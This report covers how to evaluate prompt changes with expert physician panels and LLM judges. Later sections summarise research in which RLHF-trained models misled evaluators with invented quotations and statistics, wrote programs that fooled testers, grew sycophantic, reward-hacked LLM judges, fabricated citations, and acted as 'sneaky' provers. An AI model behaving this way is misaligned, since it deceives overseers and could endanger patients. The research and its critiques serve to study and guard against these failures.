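Doctors cost more than $47 an hour. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), general internists earned an average of $128.46 an hour in May 2025, not counting benefits. Companies that recruit experts for AI developers offer doctors similar pay. Mercor's *Physician (Generalist) is no longer accepting applications*, which directs doctors to the company's pool of AI graders, lists $115 to $150 an hour. An older Mercor listing, *Medical Expert*, offered $130 to $150, plus a $30 hourly bonus for top performers. Another recruiter, Outlier (2026), offered up to $120 for writing and answering clinical questions.

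Rates in other fields vary widely. Mercor's *editor* (2026), a job posting, offered $60 to $80 an hour. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, more than four times the average lawyer's wage.

Suppose the hospital pays its doctors $130 an hour. If a doctor can compare two short summaries in ten minutes, each comparison costs about $22. If the doctor has to check both against a long set of notes, it may take an hour and cost $130.

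### How many comparisons the hospital needs

Suppose that doctors in general would prefer the new prompt's summaries in 55% of pairs. To find how many comparisons it takes to distinguish this from an even split, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard approximation:

n = (a + b)² / (4δ²)

Here δ is the preference's distance from 50%, or 0.05. Setting a to 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a nonexistent preference to 5%. Setting b to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of this size (80% power). This requires about 785 independent comparisons, or 783 by a slightly more exact formula. For 90% power, it requires 1,051.

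The formula squares δ, so detecting a preference half as strong takes four times as many comparisons. The table shows the number needed for 80% power and the cost at $130 an hour.

| True preference for the new prompt | Comparisons needed | Cost at ten minutes each | Cost at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | $106,000 | $638,000 |
| 55% | 785 | $17,000 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 196 | $4,200 | $25,000 |
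| 65% | 87 | $1,900 | $11,000 |
| 70% | 49 | $1,100 | $6,400 |

The hospital planned to compare 100 pairs and adopt the new prompt if doctors preferred it in at least 60. If doctors have no real preference, the hospital would adopt the prompt by chance about 3% of the time. If they prefer it 65% of the time, the hospital would adopt it about 88% of the time, but if they prefer it 55% of the time, that falls to 18%. The plan is sensible for a hospital that would switch only for a large improvement, as long as it doesn't treat a result of 54 as proof that the prompts are equally good.

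Lee finds that this mistake is easy to make because many real differences are small. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 human judgments each on Chatbot Arena, six had preferences within 10 points of an even split. The median preference among those six was 7.2 points from even. Detecting a preference of that size with 90% power takes about 506 judgments.

Lee recommends estimating the preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, then using that estimate to calculate the full sample size. In one example, a pilot of 50 judgments finds a 56% preference, which implies a full sample of 731. But the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the 731 is little better than a guess. A pilot can show how long a comparison takes and whether doctors understand the question, but the hospital should base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would justify switching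 prompts.

The formula also leaves out ties. If doctors see no meaningful difference in a third of the pairs, the hospital needs about 1,180 pairs to get 785 choices.

These numbers are much larger than many developers use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases that a team can run after every change. With independent human comparisons, 50 cases are enough to detect a 70% preference, and 200 are enough for 60%. Small sets can still catch serious damage. When Commey added generic rules to one prompt, the number of answers out of 30 that passed a check on citations and content fell from 26 to 9.

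A panel needs to judge more cases to detect a rare danger than to detect a strong preference. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100 is harmful, doctors would have to check 299 summaries and find none harmful. Comparing two low rates takes even more cases. In the hospital's test, doctors marked seven of the new summaries and three of the old ones as potentially harmful. If the true rates were 7% and 3%, and errors in a patient's two summaries were unrelated, the hospital would need about 470 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

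### More patients or more doctors

The hospital could have three doctors judge each pair instead of one. But their judgments of the same pair tend to be similar, so the second and third doctors add less information than two new patients would. If any two doctors' ratings of the same pair have a correlation of r, then k ratings are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.4, three ratings of one pair are worth 3 / 1.8, or about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of doctors would be worth only 2.5. To match 785 pairs judged once each, the hospital would need 471 pairs judged by three doctors each, or 1,413 ratings. At ten minutes per rating, that raises the cost from $17,000 to about $31,000.

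Experiments with real ratings support the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 budgets on datasets of emotion labels. Spreading the labels over more items did better at every budget, and the difference was significant at 14 of them. The paper cautions that this is not a rule for every project.

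Even if only one doctor judges each pair, a few doctors may not be enough, because a doctor who likes short summaries brings that preference to every pair. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their marks. If doctors' preferences between the two prompts varied by the same share, 785 comparisons divided among five doctors would be worth only about 165 independent ones as evidence of what doctors in general prefer. Divided among fifty doctors, they would be worth about 580. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits across items increased both the budget and the number of raters needed. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

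Extra ratings of the same item are worth buying when the hospital needs to be right about that item. For example, a set of reference answers for checking an LLM judge needs an accurate label for each summary. Whether to add items or ratings also depends on the measure. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items helped most when the researchers counted wins, while more ratings per item helped most when they measured the average error against human ratings. A second rating can also improve safety, because the second reader may notice an omission that the first one missed.

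Extra ratings can also make sense if new items are expensive. The most economical number of ratings per item is

k = √[((1 − r) / r) × (cost of preparing an item / cost of one rating)]

Suppose the hospital must remove names from each patient's notes before the panel's doctors can see them, and this costs three times as much as one rating. With r = 0.4, the formula gives 2.1, so two doctors should judge each pair.

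### Why a panel wears out

A hospital that has assembled a panel will want to use it again. Suppose the doctors compare each of ten new prompts with the old one, and none of the ten is actually better. With about 280 comparisons per prompt, each result has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the results will scatter around 50%. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring prompt will appear to win about 54.6% of the time by luck. There is also a 22% chance that at least one prompt will beat the old one by a statistically significant margin.

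The effect is the same if the team tries one prompt a month and keeps the best result. A stricter test for every prompt would keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, but the hospital would then need about 1,330 comparisons per prompt, instead of 785, to detect a 55% preference. It is usually cheaper to choose a winner and then test only that prompt on new patients, where any luck that helped it win will not carry over.

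Even with new patients, the team can tailor the text to the doctors' preferences. If several doctors say they like a bold list of medications at the top and the team adds one, the next round may go better even if nobody else likes the list. By then the panel is part of the optimization loop, so the team should keep a separate group of doctors for a single final test.

### Screening the candidates

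An LLM judge can reduce the number of prompts that doctors have to assess. If doctors compared 20 new prompts with the old one on 200 pairs each, at ten minutes a pair, the work would cost about $87,000. If the judge first narrowed the 20 to two finalists, it would cost about $8,700.

This saves money only if the judge keeps a good prompt among the finalists, and the prompt doctors would have liked best may be among the 18 it rejected. The team can check by including a lower-ranked prompt without telling the doctors. If the doctors prefer that prompt to the finalists, the judge is a poor screen.

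The panel's early verdicts can also be used for screening. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) have people score every system on a few items, then spend more of the remaining judgments on the leaders. At each step, the chance of choosing a system to judge next is proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With ten prompts, the leader would get about 34% of the remaining judgments and the last-placed prompt 3%, instead of 10% each. In simulations based on a large translation benchmark, concentrating on the leaders ranked the top systems more accurately. The researchers prove that this allocation is optimal if errors near the top of the ranking matter most and every system's scores vary equally, but they found that the second condition does not hold in practice.

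GDPval, by contrast, gave every model the same number of comparisons. GPT-4o's work beat the human professionals' only 12.5% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would have been enough to show that it was behind. The other 1,900 or so made its score more precise, which helps track progress over time but isn't needed to choose the best model.

### Correcting cheap scores with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap scores with a few expert ones. An LLM judge compares the two prompts' summaries for a large number of patients, N. For a separate random sample of n patients from the same population, both the judge and a doctor choose. The estimate is

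estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

where f is 1 if the judge prefers the new summary and 0 if it prefers the old one, and y records the doctor's choice in the same way. The first term is the judge's average, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the doctors and the judge.

Suppose the judge prefers the new summaries for 65% of 10,000 patients. In the smaller sample of 200, the judge prefers them for 66% and the doctors prefer them for 58%. The correction is −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

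The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the doctors agree about individual pairs. The standard error is

√[(variance of f) / N + (variance of y − f) / n]

If the LLM judge and the doctors agree on 90% of pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 doctors' choices alone. Without the LLM judge, the doctors would have to compare about 500 pairs to reach the same precision. At ten minutes a pair, the method saves about $6,000, because the LLM judgments add little to the total. Commey roughly estimates that 10,000 of them cost $100 to $500. But if the judge and the doctors agree on only 66% of pairs, the standard error rises to 4.1 points, and the hospital would get a more precise estimate from the doctors' choices alone. A later version of the method avoids this loss of precision by giving a weak judge less weight.

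The correction removes the judge's average bias, however large, but only for the prompts the doctors have checked. A new prompt may exploit the judge in a new way, so the hospital would need new labels from the doctors to correct that prompt's score. The method also treats the doctors' choices as the truth, so it can't correct a mistake they all make.

### Training a judge on physicians' scores

A team can also train a judge to score as its experts do. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers about clinical cases. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The researchers used some of the scores to train PrecepTron, a version of an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, so patients' notes can stay in the hospital. They trained it on 2 to 46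 cases for each of five tasks and tested it on other cases.

Much larger models were inconsistent judges when given only the published scoring rules. On a set of diagnostic cases marked out of 19, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 1.9 points (10% of the full mark) of the physicians' scores on only 30% and 28% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 68%, about as often as physicians did with one another (67%). Training the small model on 93 scored answers from just two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. Using the same examples to rewrite the judge's prompt with GEPA was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 72% to 63%.

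Some of these tests were narrow, and one task left only three cases for testing. Still, PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading, which is good evidence that it had learned how those panels score, but not that the panels were right. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the judge inherits its panel's preferences and biases.

The low cost of scoring with PrecepTron also let the researchers test the scoring rules. They showed GPT-5 only the beginning of each case and had PrecepTron mark thousands of answers, far more than they could have asked physicians to read. Given about the first 40 words, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks on each of the four diagnostic cases in this experiment. The researchers suspect that the rules reward good guesses as well as sound reasoning, a weakness that a larger panel using the same rules would not have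 fixed.

Buckley and colleagues tested PrecepTron on answers that nobody had optimized to raise its scores. A hospital that uses such a judge to guide optimization therefore still needs a final check by doctors whose scores were not used to train the judge.

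## Whether optimization makes wrong answers more convincing to evaluators

The sixth premise is that optimization hasn't made the panel's errors more common. If it has, more judgments won't help, because they only measure the doctors' mistaken preference more precisely.

### How a proxy inherits its raters' weaknesses

An optimizer that gets no feedback from the panel can still learn to mislead it by optimizing against a proxy. Wen and colleagues describe how this could happen in RLHF. The reward model learns its raters' preference for assertive, flattering or long text. The language model then learns to write such text, and new evaluators with the same weaknesses approve it. An LLM judge can also learn these weaknesses if it was trained on human ratings or calibrated to match a team's doctors.

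A panel can still catch errors that only the proxy makes, such as the garbled gymnastics summary in Stiennon's experiment. Errors that people share with the proxy are harder to study, because researchers need a way to establish the truth without relying on ordinary raters.

There is evidence that people's weaknesses affect their ratings. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors and another rate the same outputs for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most, while a factual error lowered it much less. In another set of outputs, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though better answers may just sound surer. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This only hints at an effect of RLHF, because Llama 2 differs from the others in many ways besides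 its training.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. The researchers then used the preference model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, to select the best of n responses. The more responses it chose from, the more sycophantic the selected ones became on two of their measures. The researchers did not train the language model further, so selection alone, which is all that a prompt loop does, can increase sycophancy.

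More recent work suggests that the inherited pressure is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of human preferences, including those from Chatbot Arena. The preferred responses validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The size of the effect depended on the subject, whether the user's claim was valid, and how the raters worked. A team therefore can't assume that its judge has or hasn't inherited a particular weakness.

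### An experiment with human evaluators

In an experiment presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues tested whether optimization makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks in which software can check the answer. In QuALITY, the model answered questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In APPS, the model wrote programs to solve programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

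The models were Llama 2 for the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Each had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so both were tiny by the standards of late 2026. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples and then applied RLHF, using three different rewards:

- For the reading questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier study.
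- Also for the reading questions, a general reward model learned from the preferences of Chatbot Arena users.
- For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

The researchers used the last reward in place of a reward model because they had too few human ratings of programs to train one. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this with a reward based on two tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

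Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the model's answers to questions about stories. They had three minutes per question and could see the story beside the model's argument. Ten university students experienced in Python evaluated its programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already used a trial round to drop people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts, and freelancers earned $3 for a right one and $1.50 for a wrong one.

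For each task, evaluators judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version had produced an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice. The table gives the change in approval, or how often evaluators judged an answer correct. It also gives their overall error rate and their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted.

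| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment.

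The false positive rates are a fair comparison because the researchers calculated them only on questions that both models had got wrong. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result doesn't depend on a few people who were easily misled. The programming result is the least certain of the three, since it comes from ten students and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators also didn't try less hard after RLHF. The freelancers used their full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests.

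The freelancers were weak evaluators from the start, however. Before RLHF, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness to test whether the flawed rewards were to blame. The models then gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments became unconvincing, and people often answered that they were unsure. This is evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

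### How the trained models misled people

On the reading questions, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. One question was about the effect of moving funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

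Contradictions often exposed the earlier model's errors. In one case, it argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end. The trained model argued consistently for its answer. It also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong choice, and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

The trained model's programs were hard to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Many wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the student's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test. The trained model had also stopped making the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

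Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, so the researchers call this "unintended sophistry". They also tried to detect it automatically from the activity inside the model. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing here.

### How approval can rise without any improvement

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct both before and after optimization, and that people accept 80% of the correct ones both times. The approval rate is

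approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that people accept, and f is the false positive rate. If f rises from 41% to 65%, approval rises from 60.5% to 72.5%. That 12-point gain consists entirely of wrong answers that people now accept. Before optimization, 34% of the accepted answers were wrong, and afterwards 45% are.

In Wen's task-specific condition, approval rose by only 6 points, and the false positive rate went up by about the same amount. Evaluators had probably also started to reject more of the correct answers, which would help explain why their overall error rate rose so much. The comparison is rough because the false positive rates cover only some of the questions.

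A team that knows the false positive rate can work backwards to the true share of correct answers:

c = (approval − f) / (a − f)

With the new rate of 65%, this correctly estimates that 50% of the new answers are right. A team that used the 41% rate measured on the old model's answers would conclude that 81% were right. Doctors' accuracy on ordinary text therefore can't be used to interpret their verdict on optimized text.

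A majority vote would make the false gain in approval larger. If three evaluators each accept a wrong answer 41% of the time and err independently, their majority accepts it 37% of the time. If optimization raises each evaluator's rate to 65%, the majority's rate rises to 72%. The false gain is then 35 points for the majority, compared with 24 for a single evaluator.

The effect could also make the new prompt look safer than the old one in the hospital's test when both are equally dangerous. Suppose each prompt produces ten harmful summaries per 100 patients. If doctors miss 41% of the old prompt's harmful summaries and 65% of the new prompt's, they will catch about six from the old prompt but only three or four from the new one.

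### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that this experiment's setup made misleading answers almost inevitable. When they ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B depending on the model, about 98% of the time. Even the original team's starting model, before any RLHF, chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

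The reason was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, it found that 86% to 88% of the cut versions did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward models none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

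A model in this position can still learn to sound right, but it can hardly learn to be right. It has no access to the passage that settles the question, and its reward model can't detect whether its answer is correct. The invented quotations therefore look more like the only way left to get a high score than a strategy chosen over honesty.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also had the model reason before it answered and gave the reward model better instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

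In another run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the full story matters. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the pattern they call reward hacking had disappeared even with text missing. This contradicts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern. The new model or instructions must have mattered too, but the researchers didn't test those two changes separately.

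The re-examination also did not repeat the human study, which is its largest gap. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those are. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more misleading. But even if the false positive rate had still risen from 41% to 65%, the higher accuracy would have reduced the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted from about 21% to 18%.

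The re-examination provides less evidence about the other two conditions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reward, although it has the same flaw. In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, one of the features that misled the students. The researchers did not retrain the programming model either, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect in programming.

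### The reply and what survives

The version of the re-examination posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen's team. They describe their work as a "model organism", an artificial case built to study a problem, and say they deliberately used flawed rewards to see what happens when supervision is poor. They stand by the word "unintended" because they say they did not train the models on deceptive examples or reward deception directly, but they accept that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

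They also defend the setup as realistic, arguing that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They hid the story from the reward model because a person with little time cannot check a long article for every answer. Earlier experiments had also asked people to judge arguments about stories they could not read in full.

The defence of the reward model is partly reasonable, because some raters are hurried and a reward model that learns from them will be partly unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones. But Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation came from the story. The defence also doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should see only a tenth of the story, a choice the reply justifies only by cost and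 common practice. The original paper called its pipeline standard without mentioning either choice, so readers could not have known that they were looking at a model organism.

People accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models, and the re-examination gives no reason to doubt those measurements. The experiment shows that optimization can make errors more convincing to people when the proxy doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, even if nobody intends it. It no longer shows that ordinary RLHF does this by default, and its percentages are a poor guide to better-built systems. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, the best-known case being the GPT-4o release.

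A team that optimizes prompts can learn at least as much from the experiment's flaw as from its result. If the hospital's LLM judge rates summaries without seeing the patients' notes, it has the same limitation as Wen's reward models. It can reward a summary for sounding complete, but it can't detect what is missing. If the software also cuts off long notes before the summarizing model reads them, no prompt can make the model report what was in the lost pages, though the optimizer may well find one that makes the summary sound thorough. The team should check for both problems before it pays any doctors.

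### Evidence from other experiments

The shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the most serious objection to Wen's experiment, because the chatbot was given the full table of product features. It was trained to advise customers who could not see those features. A language model played the customers and supplied the ratings. One version of the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given once the simulated customer had found out how the purchase turned out.

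The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's stayed at 3.71. Among buyers, 64% of those who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback regretted their purchase, compared with 23% of those who used the other. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two televisions had one, when neither did.

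The people in this study did not use an untrained chatbot, so their ratings can't show that training made the advice worse. The simulations allowed that comparison, and in them satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave top marks to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common in the paper's shopping test.

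The newest evidence comes from an LLM judge rather than people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge also got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The problems were complete, so missing information can't explain this result. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had found the same inflated approval with a different judge.

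Kenton and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained the model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. When the judge saw the critic's objections, it stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through further training, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. But the critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, so the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer.

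A panel could do the same by having another doctor or a language model briefly list the most likely errors in each summary, whichever prompt produced it, before the doctors judge it. The doctors would still have to check each objection against the notes, because nobody has shown that people resist a persuasive critic better than the Gemini judge did.

Wording alone can also produce convincing falsehoods. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Training after the initial stage, including learning from human preferences, raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking models with this later training for citations sharply increased the number of fakes. A scorer based only on surface features of the citations rated the later models' answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more.

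An optimizer could easily arrive at the instruction "cite your sources" by chance and keep it because it raises the score. A panel that doesn't look up the sources might be equally impressed. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven cause of the invented citations. The study predicted that they would concentrate where the incentive was greatest, but they did not, and the models may simply have been following instructions. The study also used no human evaluators.

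### Hurried readers and careful panels

The answer key in Wen's reading experiment came from a careful panel of several people who read without a time limit and were not among the 35 freelancers. *QuALITY* (2021), the paper that introduced the questions, checked the key by giving 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question. Their majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the harder half of the questions, which most people had failed when they had to answer quickly.

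The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against single, hurried raters than against an expert panel. Three minutes is not enough to read a 5,000-token story, so the freelancers had to rely on the model's argument. The people behind the answer key read the story and answered the questions themselves, without having to resist such an argument. No experiment here measures how often a careful panel accepts wrong answers after optimization, and the panel's success on questions without a model's argument may not carry over.

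A panel can copy the way those readers worked. Each doctor would first read the patient's notes and write down the facts the next doctor must know, then open the summaries. A doctor who has just written down an allergy is much more likely to notice when a summary omits it. This takes longer than reading two summaries and picking a favourite, but it makes the verdict depend less on how well the summaries are written.

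The hospital can also test the sixth premise directly by comparing the panel's false positive rates on the two prompts. Doctors outside the panel would first have to find wrong summaries from each prompt by checking them slowly against the notes. The team would then mix these into the panel's usual work. With about 65 wrong summaries from each prompt, judged once each, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 41% to 65%.

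Finding enough summaries with harmful errors takes the most work. If one summary in 20 contains such an error, the separate doctors would have to check about 1,300 summaries from each prompt to collect 65. Planting errors in good summaries would take far less work and would expose a panel that is careless in general. But the optimizer did not choose the wording around a planted error, so a panel could catch every planted error and still miss the ones that the new prompt makes hard to notice.

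## When experts cannot tell quality from the text alone

The seventh premise is that what matters is visible in the text. A doctor can fail to see it for three reasons. The doctor may have too little time to compare the summary with 60 pages of notes. The summary may be so confusing that even a careful reader loses track of which drugs the hospital stopped. Or it may be clear and match the notes, but recommend a plan whose faults appear only when the patient gets worse. More time and clearer writing can help a doctor find a missing drug, but they can't show how a patient will respond to treatment.

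### Text that is hard to check

Legibility is how easily a reader can tell whether a text is correct. Optimization can reduce legibility even when nobody rewards obscurity, because a score that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to write clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics problems and early models from the GPT-4 family.

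OpenAI researchers trained a model by rewarding it only when its final answer matched the key. Its accuracy rose, but its worked solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging the highly optimized solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

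The experiment doesn't show whether the contractors made errors because the writing was confusing or because they had too little time. Longer solutions take longer to read, so the contractors might have done much better with five minutes. Some of their errors may also have been reasonable judgments. The answer key determined which solutions counted as correct, but the contractors were told to judge the whole solution, so a careful reader could reject garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

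Kirchner and colleagues restored legibility by adding a much weaker model, called the verifier. Training went through several rounds of the same steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The stronger model, called the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
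3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. Their judgments played no part in the training, so they were a fair outside test. But the method kept only about half of the accuracy gain from training on correctness alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

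The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people found its errors harder to catch in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study whose flaws they disclose. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in the later rounds, while practice could have hidden part of a real decline. The paper's abstract includes the result but omits these caveats.

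In this method, the same text has to help the model reach an answer and help a reader check it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, gave the two jobs to separate models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with the translator, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method.

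The rewriting therefore barely reduced accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test legibility with human readers, so whether it helps people is unknown. The comparison may also be unfair to the older method. In their version of that method, the model could not work out the answer before writing its proof, which they name as another possible cause of the low score. A translator that must keep the solver's answer will also write a tidy explanation when that answer is wrong.

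A hospital could still apply the idea by using one prompt to extract facts from the notes and another to turn those facts into a summary. A doctor could then check the list of facts against the notes line by line, which is easier than checking prose.

### Why more time and more sources may not be enough

The 45-second limit is artificial, as was the three-minute limit Wen's freelancers had for a long story. An obvious remedy is to give evaluators more time and let them look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, with a discouraging result. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

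In the second of two experiments, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave them.

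The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave, where participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but it mostly gave them reasons to believe what they had already read.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers, though two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the results don't show that working without the answers is better. They do suggest that a panel loses accuracy by reading the model's answer first.

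Suppose people working alone are right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A person and the model would then agree on 61.5% of two-choice questions, and the answer they agreed on would be right 89% of the time. The other 38.5% would need further investigation. If people see the model's answer first, agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because they may be deferring to the model.

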